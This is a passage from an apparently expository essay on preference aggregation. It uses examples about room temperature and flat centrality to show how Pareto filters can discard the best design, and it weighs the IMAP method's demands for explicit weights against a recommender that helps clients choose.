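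In one of these problems, a feature's ideal value is in the middle of its range. For example, an office manager wants low costs and a temperature of 20 degrees, and any cost can go with any temperature from 15 to 25. The filter keeps only designs at 25 degrees if it maximises temperature, and only those at 15 if it minimises it. Either way, it removes the best design, which is the cheapest one at 20 degrees.

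Disagreement can have the same effect even when nobody has an ideal value in mind. Suppose two flatmates disagree about how central their flat should be, on a scale f from 0 (the edge of town) to 1 (the centre). One gives each flat a score of √f, so she cares most about not being at the very edge. The other gives it 1 − f², so he minds the centre much more than the area around it. Their combined score is 1 at either end but about 1.47 at f = 0.40. A filter that assumes centrality should be maximised or minimised keeps only the ends. If their scores were f and 1 − f, and one person's score counted for more, an end would be best and the filter would keep it. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* contrasts two of its problems in this way, changing only the shapes of the preferences, not their directions.

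These examples disprove any general guarantee that the filter keeps the best design. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* claims only this much for them, and says that they don't show how often the filter removes the best design in practice. The examples also depend on applying the filter to features such as temperature and centrality. If the agent applies it to the flatmates' own scores, the filter can't remove the flat with the highest combined score, because any flat that was at least as good for both of them and better for one would have a higher total. But this version of the filter doesn't shorten the list here, because every move towards the centre pleases one flatmate and displeases the other.

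The proposed alternative is *Integrative Maximisation of Aggregated Preferences*, or IMAP. Each person k states how much he or she likes every level of every feature i, which gives a preference function z. IMAP then selects the design f that maximises

Z(f) = sum over all i and k of [w(k) · w(k, i) · z(k, i)(f_i)],

where w(k) is how much person k counts in the group and w(k, i) is how much feature i counts for that person. Wolfert applies the method to planning a marine installation and to allocating vessels, and it returns a single best design in each case.

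That works if the group can supply the functions and weights, but the recommender considered here doesn't have them. With one client and the five flats, maximising Z means maximising u(x; w1), and the agent doesn't know w1. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* argues that IMAP needs no more information about preferences than selecting from a Pareto set does, since that selection also depends on preferences. This is true of the information needed for a perfect choice, but a client selecting from a set doesn't have to put her preferences into words. She can pick x1 over x4 without working out that her weight is below 0.511, whereas IMAP needs a figure from her before it can start.

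A group also has to agree on w(k), and the best option can depend heavily on it. If the two people with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 count equally, x2 has the highest weighted average utility. If the first counts twice as much as the second, x1 does, and if the second counts three times as much as the first, x4 does. In one of the six problems, swapping the two people's weights moves the best design to the opposite side of the range. A program can calculate the best flat for any w(k), but the flatmates have to choose w(k) themselves. If they can't agree, the agent could show them x1, x2 and x4, with each person's utility beside each flat, so they can see what each would be giving up.
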